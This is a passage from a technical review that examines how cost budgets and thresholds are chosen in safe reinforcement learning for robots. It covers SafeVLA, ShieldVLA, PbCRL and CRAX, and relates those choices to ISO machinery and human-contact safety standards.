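The budget affects training only through the Lagrange multiplier, which has a step size of 0.05, and training lasts 20 to 100 updates. If the average cost stayed at 0.3, well over the budget, 20 updates would raise the multiplier by only 0.1. The multiplier's starting value can therefore matter as much as the budget. On one simulated task, the robot finished without a collision in 38 percent of episodes when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2, 48 percent at 0.3 and 26 percent at 0.6. The team chose 0.2 but reports no similar test of other budgets.

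Another experiment on the same task suggests that the budget contributed little. With a starting value of 0.3, removing the adaptive multiplier reduced the rate of safe success from 48 to 46 percent and raised the overall success rate from 60 to 68 percent. This version probably kept the multiplier fixed, in which case the budget had no effect on it, yet it succeeded safely almost as often.

At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* notes that this doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint once deployed. The paper doesn't report the predicted cost of a policy trained on reward alone, so we can't tell how strict the budget is.

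The tests are stricter than the training, because a single contact disqualifies an episode from counting as a safe success. On the obstacle layouts used for training, the robot hit an obstacle in about 27 percent of simulated test episodes, averaged over 16 tasks. This isn't very surprising, since the policy's budget would allow prolonged contact in one sequence out of five.

### Fifty trials on a physical arm

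The team then tested each method on physical Franka arms, with ten trials on each of five tabletop tasks. A box stood between the object and its destination. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of trials. The other methods started from the OpenVLA-OFT policy. WoVR also trains in a video model but has no safety constraint, and SafeVLA uses a Lagrange multiplier without a video model.

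| Method | Trials completed, out of 50 | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 5 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

These results are good evidence that a safety signal learned in simulation can help on a physical robot. WoVR touched the box in two thirds of the trials it completed, while SafeDojo touched it in 3 of 38. The team advises caution because the trials were few, but SafeDojo's 35 safe successes against WoVR's 18 is a large difference.

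It is less clear how often SafeDojo's robot touches things, because the team doesn't report contacts in the 12 trials that the robot failed to complete. Contact could have occurred in anywhere from 3 to 15 of the 50 trials, or 6 to 30 percent. The budget of 0.2 doesn't narrow that range, because it limits predicted contact in generated video, and the team set no limit on how often the physical arm could hit the box.

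The team also doesn't say which budget it used to train SafeVLA for this comparison. A tighter or looser budget might have changed how many tasks SafeVLA completed and how often it touched the box.

### One fifth of the cost without constraints

SafeVLA comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a Peking University team that overlaps with the one behind Safety-Gymnasium. Their robot moves through simulated houses and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. An episode lasts up to 600 steps, and the cost counts five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

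- colliding in a narrow corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the one it is handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove or a gas canister

Each violation adds a cost of 1, whatever its kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some violations are worse than others, but they wanted a clear baseline. They also argue that severity depends on context, since broken glass in a laboratory is more serious than a dropped cup at home.

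SafeVLA sets the budget at 20 percent of the safety cost incurred by FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting policy on task reward alone. The paper calls deriving a limit from an unconstrained baseline a common practice that "avoids arbitrary absolute values", and cites the FOCOPS and Safety-Gymnasium papers.

FOCOPS set its budgets at 50 percent of the baseline's cost, and Safety-Gymnasium used a fixed budget of 25, so neither paper is a source for the 20 percent figure. A percentage adjusts the budget to the task, but the choice of percentage can be as arbitrary as the choice of a fixed number.

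Zhang and colleagues tested their choice of budget, which most of the studies covered so far did not. On the object-finding task, where FLaRe's cost settled at about 11.6 per episode, they compared budgets of 10, 20 and 50 percent of that cost, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, but they report that the 10 percent budget might slightly reduce the success rate. They chose 20 percent to balance cost against task success, and don't discuss whether two violations per episode would be acceptable in someone's home.

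The table compares the budgets with the measured costs. I calculated the second and third budgets from FLaRe's test costs because the paper gives the baseline for its budget only for the first task.

| Task | FLaRe's test cost | Budget at 20% | SafeVLA's test cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 1.42 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 43.36 | 8.67 | 8.08 or 8.98 |

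The last entry has two values because the main results give 8.084 and a later table gives 8.984 for what should be the same policy. One is probably a typing error, but the budget lies between them, so it is unclear whether SafeVLA met its budget on the hardest task.

### How the budget shapes the reported improvement

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduces cost by 83.58 percent compared with FLaRe. This figure sums the costs on all three tasks, so the third task dominates it. More importantly, the budget largely determined the reduction in advance, as it did on the velocity tasks. A policy that incurred exactly 20 percent of FLaRe's cost on each task would have reduced cost by 80 percent.

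SafeVLA met a strict budget without losing task performance. Its success rate was slightly higher than FLaRe's on all three tasks, for example 86.5 percent against 82.2 percent when finding an object. FLaRe with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour succeeded less often than SafeVLA on every task and had at least twice the cost.

On the object-finding task, SafeVLA met its budget of 2.32 in ordinary tests but exceeded it when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the houses. Its cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 across the four conditions they tested, still far below FLaRe's cost in unchanged houses.

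The baseline also depends on test conditions. FLaRe's cost on the same task rose from 12.4 to 41.5 when the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. A budget set at 20 percent of the higher cost would be 8.3, more than three times the one they used. A robot in a home will hear varied wording, so it isn't obvious which baseline cost should determine its budget.

The formal definition gives each of the five kinds of violation its own budget, but the training equations in the appendix add the costs together and use one budget and one multiplier. This is a problem because the robot can offset more violations of one kind with fewer of another.

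| Kind of violation | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.79 | 0.535 |
| Unseen obstacle | 3.73 | 1.090 |
| Fragile objects | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.01 | 1.770 |

Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category compared with the policy they started from, but contact with dangerous equipment was about three times as frequent as with FLaRe. If these averages come from 200 episodes, the size of the object-finding test, violations rose from 4 to 13, which may be partly chance. A separate budget for dangerous equipment could have prevented this increase, but a total budget of 2.32 could not, because 13 violations are less than 3 percent of what it allows over 200 episodes.

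The team also ran the pick-up task on a physical robot with two arms. They published videos and say the robot avoided obstacles much as it did in simulation, but they don't report the number of trials, the success rate or the cost, so we don't know whether the physical robot would have met the budget. They say more extensive physical testing is a necessary next step.

### Filtering actions instead of limiting an average

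*VLSA* (2025) objects to SafeVLA's whole approach. It argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, so nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is working. Its proposed method, AEGIS, adds an explicit safety layer to an existing policy without retraining it. The layer checks each action against a geometric boundary around obstacles and changes the action if necessary.

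A filter of this kind needs no budget, because it is meant to block every violation. But in the *SafeDojo* team's simulated tests, AEGIS had collisions in about 18 percent of episodes on the training layouts. SafeDojo had collisions in 27 percent, but it completed 64.5 percent of the tasks, while AEGIS completed 32 percent. On the physical arms, AEGIS completed 9 of 50 trials, 8 of them without contact.

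*SafeDojo* attributes the difficulty to the precise geometric models and camera calibration that such filters require. Someone also has to choose the filter's boundary. If it keeps the arm five centimetres from every object, the arm may be unable to reach into a cluttered cupboard, but at five millimetres a small error in the camera's position could cause a collision.

### Learning which states are safe

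ShieldVLA tries to avoid the weaknesses of an average limit without a filter. Like FISOR, which learned from recorded data, it uses reachability analysis to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. Tayal and Nambi begin with a safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. They then train a network, the safety critic, to estimate the worst margin that lies ahead. Its training target for each step is

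(1 − γ) × current margin + γ × the smaller of (current margin, next step's value)

If γ is 0.99, the current margin is 0.5 and the next step's value is −0.2, the target is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (−0.2), or about −0.19. The robot hasn't hit anything yet, but the critic learns to classify its action as unsafe because a collision is coming.

If the critic's estimate is above a threshold δ, training improves only task reward, and if it is at or below δ, training only pushes the policy towards safer actions. SafeVLA instead uses its multiplier to weigh cost against reward at every step, including steps where the robot is in no danger.

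Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on five simulated tasks. "Budget" in the table is a setting from their appendix, discussed below.

| Task | Budget | Cost without constraints | SafeVLA's cost | ShieldVLA's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 3.0 | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a TurtleBot | 3.0 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Finding an object | 2.32 | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Finding and fetching | 8.67 | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
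| Reaching with a Franka arm | 2.0 | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The ShieldVLA paper reports that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57 percent on average compared with SafeVLA. The costs in the table don't quite give this figure, since the five reductions average 47 percent and the summed costs fall by 55 percent. The reductions range from 21 percent when finding an object to 74 percent for the Franka arm.

On all five tasks, ShieldVLA also completed a larger share of episodes without any violation, by an average of 13 percentage points. The improvement is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain. SafeVLA's cost on the Franka task was almost seven times the listed budget. If Tayal and Nambi used the same budget for SafeVLA, its training failed to enforce the constraint on that task, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

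The gate itself may explain little of the reduction in cost. On the TurtleBot task, Tayal and Nambi also tried using the same safety critic as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier instead of a gate. The cost was 14.6 for SafeVLA, 7.8 with the penalty and 6.9 with the gate. The gate did raise the share of episodes completed without a violation from 33 to 54 percent.

### The thresholds that remain

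Tayal and Nambi present the learned boundary as an alternative to limiting expected cost, but their method still has a cost budget. This budget controls how strongly training pushes the policy towards safety in states that the critic considers unsafe. The strength adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier but can't fall below 0.5, so training keeps pushing the policy towards safety in those states even when the robot is well within its budget.

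ShieldVLA gives no reason for any of its five budgets. Two of them, 2.32 and 8.67, almost certainly come from SafeVLA, because they are 20 percent of FLaRe's costs on the same two tasks. But ShieldVLA uses a different unconstrained policy as its baseline. That policy's cost on the fetching task was only 14.1, so a budget of 8.67 allows 61 percent of the unconstrained cost instead of 20 percent. The budgets for the car, the TurtleBot and the Franka arm allow about 7, 14 and 4 percent of the unconstrained cost.

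The TurtleBot's test cost is also hard to compare directly with its budget, because training episodes last up to 100 steps and test episodes up to 400. If cost accumulates at a constant rate, a budget of 3 in training corresponds to 12 in a full-length test, so ShieldVLA's cost of 6.9 may be within the budget. The Franka arm has the same time limit in training and testing, and its cost of 3.5 was above its budget of 2. However, its training and test costs may be on different scales, because the training signal came from scored images and the test cost from a contact sensor.

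The gate threshold δ is another choice, ranging from 0.05 to 0.2 across the five tasks. Tayal and Nambi tested several values on the car task. Raising δ from 0 to 0.15 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and the success rate only from 42 to 41 percent. The threshold can therefore control unsafe behaviour much as a budget does. They acknowledge that where unsafe events are very rare, the threshold becomes "effectively a hand-tuned hyperparameter", and that a physical robot would need a new value.

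A less visible threshold lies in the safety margin. A vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The researchers weight the answers by importance, using whole numbers from 1 to 5 that they set by hand, and fit a formula that converts the total into a probability that the image comes from an episode with a violation. The margin is zero when this probability is 50 percent. In general,

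probability = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

so a margin of 0.2 corresponds to about 45 percent and a margin of 0.05 to about 49 percent. If we ignore discounting, the gate lets the robot pursue reward as long as the worst image ahead is slightly less likely than not to belong to an unsafe episode. Requiring a probability below 1 percent would take a threshold of about 4.6.

The 50 percent figure is not the probability of a collision, because the fitting procedure gives safe and unsafe episodes equal total weight and labels every image from an unsafe episode as unsafe, including harmless early ones. It is still a choice about where safety ends, but Tayal and Nambi don't defend it as a level of risk, and it follows from using zero as the boundary.

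The scores are also not very accurate. On the object-finding task, given one image from an unsafe episode and one from a safe episode, the image from the unsafe episode is scored as more dangerous only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is partly because many images from unsafe episodes show nothing dangerous. The lower costs suggest that the critic can still learn something from these scores, but the boundary it learns may be far from the true one.

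### Where each budget came from

The table lists the budgets and the reasons that the researchers give for them.

| Study | Robot | Cost | Budget | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated mobile robot with an arm; videos of a physical two-armed robot | 1 per violation, with five kinds added together | 20% of FLaRe's cost (2.32 for finding an object) | Common practice; a balance between safety and success in a test of three percentages |
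| *SafeDojo* | Simulated and physical Franka arms | Average of the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities | 0.2 | None stated |
| Tayal and Nambi, household tasks | Simulated mobile robot with an arm | Total safety cost per episode | 2.32 and 8.67 | None stated, but the values match 20% of FLaRe's costs |
| Tayal and Nambi, other tasks | Simulated car, TurtleBot and Franka arm | Total safety cost per episode | 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0 | None stated |

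## Can an experiment avoid committing to one budget?

Most of the budgets covered so far have no stated justification. Instead of committing to one budget, a researcher can report results at several, let whoever uses the robot choose, infer a budget from people's judgements, or fix a level of task performance and minimize cost. All four options still require someone to choose a number, though that number may not be a budget and that person may not be the researcher.

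### Results at several budgets

Tomilin and colleagues point out that safety requirements differ between uses. A self-driving car can't avoid all risk among unpredictable pedestrians, whereas a nuclear reactor's controller has no margin for error. They therefore made the budget adjustable in CRAX and trained PPO with a multiplier at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each budget. Reward fell much more when they lowered the budget from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised the budget from 25 to 35.

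This asymmetry alone is no reason to prefer a budget of 25, because we should expect the same pattern around almost any budget. Suppose that the best policy earns a reward of 10 at a budget of 15 and 20 at a budget of 35. A robot could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies. Its average cost would be at most 25 and its average reward would be 15, so the best policy at a budget of 25 must earn at least 15. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 therefore loses at least 5, and loosening it to 35 gains at most 5. The same argument works for budgets of 40, 50 and 60. Trained policies may not follow this pattern exactly, because they are not the best possible ones.

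The size of the asymmetry could be more informative, because it shows how sharply the trade-off changes near 25. But on the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO already has a cost below 25. Raising the budget to 35 can't allow any useful new behavior there, so including these tasks would make loosening the budget look less valuable on average.

A sweep can also show how much reward is lost for each unsafe step removed from the budget. In the experiments with a uniform budget of 20, for example, lowering the Button budget from 40 to 20 reduced the reward of PPO with the true cost by 6.34, or about 0.32 per step. Someone who knew how much harm an unsafe step does could compare that harm with the lost reward.

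Since the CRAX sweep used only one algorithm, it can't show whether the ranking of algorithms depends on the budget. That algorithm was also unusually cautious. It nearly always met the budget of 25 but rarely had the highest reward among the safe methods. P3O, which had the highest safe reward on eight of the 24 tasks, might respond quite differently to a change in budget. Soft actor-critic with a multiplier might too. Under a budget of 25, its costs were only 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, so raising the budget to 35 would probably have changed very little.

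Computing time is becoming a weaker reason for testing only one budget. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that equivalent runs in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. At those speeds, running the full set at three budgets would take about six weeks, compared with nearly three years in Safety-Gymnasium.

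CRAX also varies the speed threshold, though it presents this as a change in difficulty. For the Ant, the threshold falls from 2.62 metres per second at Level 1 to 1.97 at Level 2 and 1.31 at Level 3, while the budget stays at 25. For running robots, this is probably the more informative sweep, because the threshold determines how fast the robot can run for most of the episode.

### A wider range of budgets

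The largest budget in the CRAX sweep is little more than twice the smallest. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, in which the largest budget is 33 times the smallest. Its benchmark uses simulated robot hands that play the piano, and the sweep used four hands playing "The Great Gate of Kiev". Cost measures how far the motors' total power rises above a reference level at each step. Each episode lasts 36 seconds, or 720 steps.

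The benchmark calculates its standard budgets from the length of the piece. The budget is 0.05 per step when cost records whether a violation happened or what share of the joints were in violation, and 0.02 per step when cost measures the size of the excess. This piece has 720 steps, so the second rule gives a budget of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. The other three budgets are simple multiples of 14.4.

| Budget | Multiple of the standard budget | Average cost allowed per step |
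|---|---|---|
| 4.32 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| 14.4 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 43.2 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 144 | 10 | 0.2 |

If cost is the excess power as a fraction of the reference level, a budget of 14.4 would let the hands exceed the reference power by 2 percent throughout the piece, or use twice the reference power for about 0.7 seconds. The rule at least scales the budget with the length of the piece, unlike a fixed budget of 25. But Xu and colleagues don't explain the rates of 0.02 and 0.05, and they describe the thresholds behind the costs as "benchmark parameters for controlled evaluation".

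Two algorithms, CPO and CUP, were trained for 5 million steps with three seeds at each budget. When the budget was 4.32, both ended with an average cost above it. Hands that stay still should use very little power, so a policy that meets this budget almost certainly exists, and the algorithms failed to find one during training. A researcher who tested only a budget of 43.2 would not have discovered this.

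With CPO, the two tighter budgets led to lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones, as we would expect. With CUP, the loosest budget led to the least accurate playing. The budget can't explain this, because any policy that satisfies a budget of 43.2 also satisfies one of 144. The result could plausibly be due to chance, since results from three seeds can be very uncertain. It could also be because the algorithms maximise a reward that includes finger placement as well as correct notes, so a policy with a higher reward could still play less accurately.

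A sweep is most useful when researchers report the results for each budget separately. If they average the results, the score depends on which budgets they chose, much as it would with a single budget. Suppose a method has a cost of 20 at every budget. At budgets of 15, 25 and 35, its cost is 1.33, 0.80 and 0.57 times the budget. The average is 0.90, so the method appears to comply, even though it exceeds the strictest budget and its cost doesn't change with the budget. Replacing the budget of 35 with one of 5 would raise the average to 2.04.

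### Leaving the budget to the user

A sweep produces a separate policy for each budget. A researcher could instead train one policy that takes the budget as an input, along with the robot's sensor readings, so the user can choose a budget when the robot starts work.

A policy trained with Sauté RL could in principle be used with different budgets, because it observes the remaining budget, which starts at 1. A user could start an episode at 0.5 to allow half as much cost. But if every training episode started at 1, the policy would have observed 0.5 only after incurring some cost, perhaps far from the starting position. It would never have observed a value above 1, so there would be little reason to trust it with a larger budget.

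Training with a different budget in each episode would avoid committing to one. The simulator could draw a budget between 5 and 50, give it to the policy as an input, and penalise the robot once it had used that amount. A method with a Lagrange multiplier would need a different multiplier for each budget, because a penalty large enough to enforce 5 would make the robot far too cautious at 50. A second network could learn the multiplier for each budget.

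The experiment would then need to test the policy at budgets not used in training. If the policy trained at 10, 20 and 40, a test at 30 would show whether it can meet a budget between those values, and a test at 5 would show whether it can meet a stricter budget than any in training. Its cost should also rise and fall with the budget, because a policy with a cost of 4 at every setting would stay within every budget, but the user's choice would have no effect.

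The results for PPOSauté in CRAX suggest that including a budget in a policy's observations is not enough to keep the policy within it. PPOSauté met the budget of 25 on only 25 percent of tasks across the three levels, the lowest share of any method that accounts for cost. Tomilin and colleagues found that it satisfied the budget on the reaching and pathway tasks but otherwise behaved much like PPO without constraints. Users have little reason to expect a policy to stay within other budgets if it exceeds the one it trained with.

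Even if a policy follows its budget closely, somebody has to choose that budget. There is good reason to let a warehouse manager choose, because the manager knows more than a benchmark designer about who walks past the robot. But the manager would also need to know what one unit of cost means and how much work the robot can do at each budget. The designer still chooses the range of budgets used in training, which determines the strictest budget the manager can rely on.

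### Learning the limit from labels

People may find it easier to judge whether a robot behaved safely than to set a numerical limit on unsafe behaviour. PbCRL, the preference-based method from Li and colleagues, is designed to learn a cost function from such judgements, and it fixes the budget at 0.

The learned cost can be negative, so this zero is the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable episodes, and an acceptable episode can still include some unsafe steps. If the true budget is 20, an episode with 15 unsafe steps should have a learned cost below 0, and one with 27 should have a cost above 0.

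The training data consist of pairs of episodes. For each pair, a label records which episode is safer, and two further labels record whether each episode is acceptable. The method assumes that

probability that episode A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(learned cost of A − learned cost of B))

and adjusts the cost function until these probabilities fit the labels. It treats a safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that is exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0. An episode with a learned cost of −2 therefore has an 88 percent probability of being safe, and one with a learned cost of 2 has a 12 percent probability.

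The comparisons alone can't determine the budget. Adding 10 to the learned cost of every episode would leave the differences between episodes unchanged, so the method would predict the same preferences. Only the safe and unsafe labels determine where zero lies. Li and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the true limit as "implicitly embedded within the collected preference labels".

Correct labels can still hide a violation, because each label describes one episode but the constraint applies to the average. Suppose nine episodes have no unsafe steps and a tenth has 300. The true average is 30, which exceeds a budget of 20. If the learned cost is −1 for each safe episode and 3 for the unsafe one, the learned average is −0.6, and the policy appears to comply because the labels don't show how far the tenth episode exceeded the budget.

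PbCRL tries to correct for this by pushing the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. In the example, a learned cost of 10 for the bad episode would bring the average to 0.1, just over the limit. Li and colleagues start with δ = 1 and adjust it during training so that the share of episodes the model considers unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. They found that the method underestimated risk without the extra margin and became too cautious when starting at δ = 2. So δ, though not called a budget, helps determine how strict the learned constraint is.

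The table compares the true cost of the trained policies with the budget used to assign the labels. PPO-BT learns from similar labels but without the extra margin, and RLSF learns a cost of either 0 or 1 for each step.

| Task | Budget behind the labels | PbCRL's cost | PPO-BT's cost | RLSF's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.66 | 5.58 | 3.26 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.62 | 4.91 | 3.66 |
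| Humanoid | 5 | 4.85 | 5.89 | 4.05 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

PbCRL came close to the budget on all six tasks without receiving it as a number. However, in these tasks a program, rather than people, labeled each episode by comparing its true cost with the budget that the researchers had chosen. The experiment is good evidence that PbCRL can recover a limit from consistent labels, but it doesn't show what limit people would want.

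People would also be much less consistent than the program. It can distinguish 20 unsafe steps from 21 every time, which a person watching a video could hardly do. Li and colleagues assume the feedback is free of noise and inconsistency, and list this as a limitation. People may also disagree about what is safe, in which case the learned budget depends on whose labels the researchers collect.

The amount of labelling is another obstacle. Each method could use 20,000 queries per task, of which PbCRL used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it. If each query required a person to watch two 20-second episodes, all 20,000 would take about 220 hours. If the budget changed afterwards, the comparisons would still be valid, but somebody would have to decide again which episodes were acceptable.

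### Copying an expert's limit

Learning from demonstrations requires no labels. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) considers a robot that can measure cost but doesn't know the reward or the budget. The robot has to learn both from ten recorded episodes of an expert doing the task.

The method first sets the budget to the expert's average cost per episode. A network called a discriminator then learns to tell the expert's actions from the robot's, and the robot earns reward when its actions look like the expert's. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget.

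Shao and colleagues show that imitation without a constraint doesn't reliably reproduce the expert's safety. GAIL, an existing imitation method, earned 95 percent of the expert's reward on both PointGoal1 and HalfCheetah, but exceeded the expert's cost by 7.3 steps per episode on PointGoal1 and by 392 on HalfCheetah. A version of the new method that tunes the multiplier on held-out data earned 95 percent of the reward on PointGoal1 and 81 percent on HalfCheetah, with no excess cost on either. It still exceeded the expert's cost on six of the 12 tasks, by up to 13.3 steps.

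The experts were policies that the researchers had trained with constrained reinforcement learning. Their average cost was 51.1 on PointGoal1 and 57.9 on DoggoGoal1. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, PPO trained on reward alone had costs of about 48 and 57 on the tasks of the same names. The software differs, so the comparison is rough, but on these tasks the imitating robot seems to have taken from the experts a budget that would hardly constrain a policy trained on reward alone.

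Demonstrations from human experts would raise another problem, because their average cost reflects the experts' skill as well as what they consider acceptable. A driver who clips the kerb twice a month doesn't necessarily find that acceptable, and a very careful driver who never clips it might still accept that a robot occasionally will.

Researchers must also decide how to turn the demonstrations into a budget. Shao and colleagues use the average cost for their own methods. For LGAIL, an earlier method that needs a limit as an input, they use 90 percent of the cost of the expert's safest episode. On CarButton1, the expert's cost averaged 196.6 with a reported spread of 25.4. If the costs followed a bell curve, the safest of ten episodes would typically have a cost of about 157, giving a limit of about 142. The same demonstrations could therefore produce a budget of 197 or 142, depending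 on the rule used.

### Fixing performance and minimising cost

A researcher can also reverse the constrained problem, so that the robot has to reach a certain level of performance as safely as it can:

minimise E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] subject to E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] ≥ b

where b is the lowest acceptable reward. A multiplier can enforce this constraint too. It now puts weight on reward, rising when the robot earns less than b and falling when it earns more.

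This removes the problem of a budget that isn't binding. On the Walker Pathway task, where unconstrained PPO already met the budget of 25 with a cost of 15, the robot would have to look for a way to earn the same reward at a lower cost.

A number for the task can also be easier to justify than one for safety. If a hospital needs 30 deliveries per shift, that figure comes from the hospital's work and not from a benchmark. How dangerous the robot's behaviour is then depends on how demanding the figure is. Tomilin and colleagues show one episode of Point Goal in which PPO reached 33 goals by cutting straight through hazards, while CRPO, a constrained method, reached 31 and went around most of them. A requirement of 30 goals would favour CRPO's route, but a requirement of 33 might force the robot through the hazards. That difference of three goals could matter more for safety than the choice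 between budgets of 15 and 35.

The reversed problem is riskier when the researcher chooses badly. A cost budget that is too strict usually makes the robot do too little. But if the required reward is too high for any policy to reach, the multiplier on reward keeps rising and the robot learns to almost ignore cost, with nothing in the problem to limit how much it incurs. A researcher could add a cost budget, but would then have to choose that number as well.

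Benchmark rewards also rarely measure anything as concrete as deliveries. A total reward of 3,000 on HalfCheetah has no obvious practical meaning, so a researcher might set b at 80 percent of the reward that unconstrained PPO earns. The requirement would then depend on the baseline, as the speed limits for running robots did. A better baseline would raise b, which might force the robot to take more risks.

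## Does any acceptable-risk reasoning support the chosen numbers?

The most direct way to justify a budget would be to decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate how many unsafe steps would cause that much. Safety engineers reason roughly this way about other machines. Ray and colleagues appealed to safety engineering practice when they proposed limits on cost, but did no such calculation for the limit of 25. Other researchers have come closer by taking a force limit from studies of human contact or starting from a stated probability of failure.

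### Does less cost ever stop mattering?

Ray and colleagues argue that making a system safe means reducing harm, which in practice means keeping the system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. They cite a textbook on safety-critical systems, a primer on system safety and NASA's general safety requirements. They describe the budget as the saturation point, where further reductions in cost stop making the system "meaningfully or usefully safer".

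Some costs have a point below which reducing them further brings little benefit. If a motor's insulation degrades above a certain temperature, always keeping the motor 30 degrees below it instead of 20 adds little protection. An engineer could find that point by testing motors.

Collisions with people are different. If every unsafe step has the same small chance of injuring someone, going from 25 steps to 24 prevents as much harm as going from 65 to 64. Ray and colleagues come close to assuming this when they defend cost rate as a measure of safety during training, writing that equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". On that assumption, harm keeps falling until no unsafe steps remain, so a positive budget needs some further reason. Perhaps the robot's work is valuable enough to justify the remaining risk, or the risk is tiny compared with others in the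 same building.

To apply the saturation test to a budget of 25, Ray and colleagues would have had to show that a robot with 25 unsafe steps per episode is about as safe as one with 10 and noticeably safer than one with 40. Their experiments can't show this because they measure cost and reward but not harm. It is hard to see how they could measure harm, since nothing happens to a simulated robot when it enters a painted circle.

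Tomilin and colleagues' contrast between driving and nuclear reactor control doesn't justify a budget of 25 either. They say the aim in driving is to minimise unsafe behaviour, which taken literally means keeping cost as low as possible. A reactor with no margin for error needs a budget of zero.

### How engineers set limits

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, a designer identifies a machine's hazards, then estimates the risk from each one using the severity and probability of the possible harm. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way. A budget for a hazard zone includes none of this information, so it doesn't show whether anyone is in the zone or what would happen to them.

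Two other standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, cover safety functions, such as a system that stops a robot arm when someone opens a gate. They grade these functions by reliability, often measured as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A budget set per episode is harder to compare across machines than an hourly rate, because an episode may last eight seconds or a minute.

British safety law also uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A designer must keep reducing a risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This resembles Ray and colleagues' saturation point, but it depends on the difficulty of the precautions as well as the harm. If a designer could halve a robot's unsafe steps with almost no loss of reward, the principle would require it, even if the robot were already within its budget. Training with a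 Lagrange multiplier does nearly the opposite, because the penalty weakens once cost is below the budget.

For robots that share a workspace with people, engineers have more specific limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, lets a moving robot touch someone if the force and pressure stay below a maximum for that part of the body. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that these maximums come from thresholds of pain sensitivity. The specification treats each body part as a spring, so the most energy that the robot may transfer to it is

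E = F² / (2k)

where F is the permissible force and k is the spring constant. It also assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the energy of the impact goes into the body part. This gives a speed limit of

v = F / √(μk), where μ = (robot mass × body-part mass) / (robot mass + body-part mass)

and both masses are effective masses, which count only what is moving in the collision.

Suppose the permissible force is 100 newtons, the spring constant is 40,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 4 kilograms for the robot and 1 kilogram for the body part. The robot may then transfer 0.125 joules and move at up to 0.56 metres per second. These inputs are made up, but an engineer would do the same calculation. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses the same quantities to keep a robot below its speed limit.

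This limit is lower for a heavier robot or a more sensitive body part. Unlike the speed thresholds in the running tasks, it doesn't rise when an unconstrained robot learns to move faster.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the specification and the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 standard cover blunt contacts, but that no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp ones. The paper uses limits on contact energy to derive force limits for its own robot, and reports that no measured force exceeded them in tests with a device that imitates body parts of different stiffness.

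The limits may also be too cautious in some situations. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) points out that most injury studies clamp the body part, which is the worst case because it can't recoil. The researchers therefore ran preliminary collision experiments without clamping, using pig feet as a substitute for human hands and varying the robot's speed, its mass and the shape of the part that hit the foot.

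*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, describes newer studies that distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain people can tolerate and give statistical thresholds instead of a single limit. The thresholds are particularly useful here because they could show what proportion of people a given contact would hurt.

But all these limits apply to one contact at a time. A maximum force, like a limit from a data sheet, can define which steps count as unsafe, but it doesn't determine how many unsafe steps to allow.

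### Deriving a budget from harm

To get from harm to a budget, we need three inputs: the harm rate that people will tolerate, the length of an episode, and the probability that one unit of cost causes harm. The budget is then

d = tolerable harms per hour × episode length in hours / probability of harm per unit of cost

The first two terms give the harm that one episode may cause on average, and dividing by the third converts it into units of cost.

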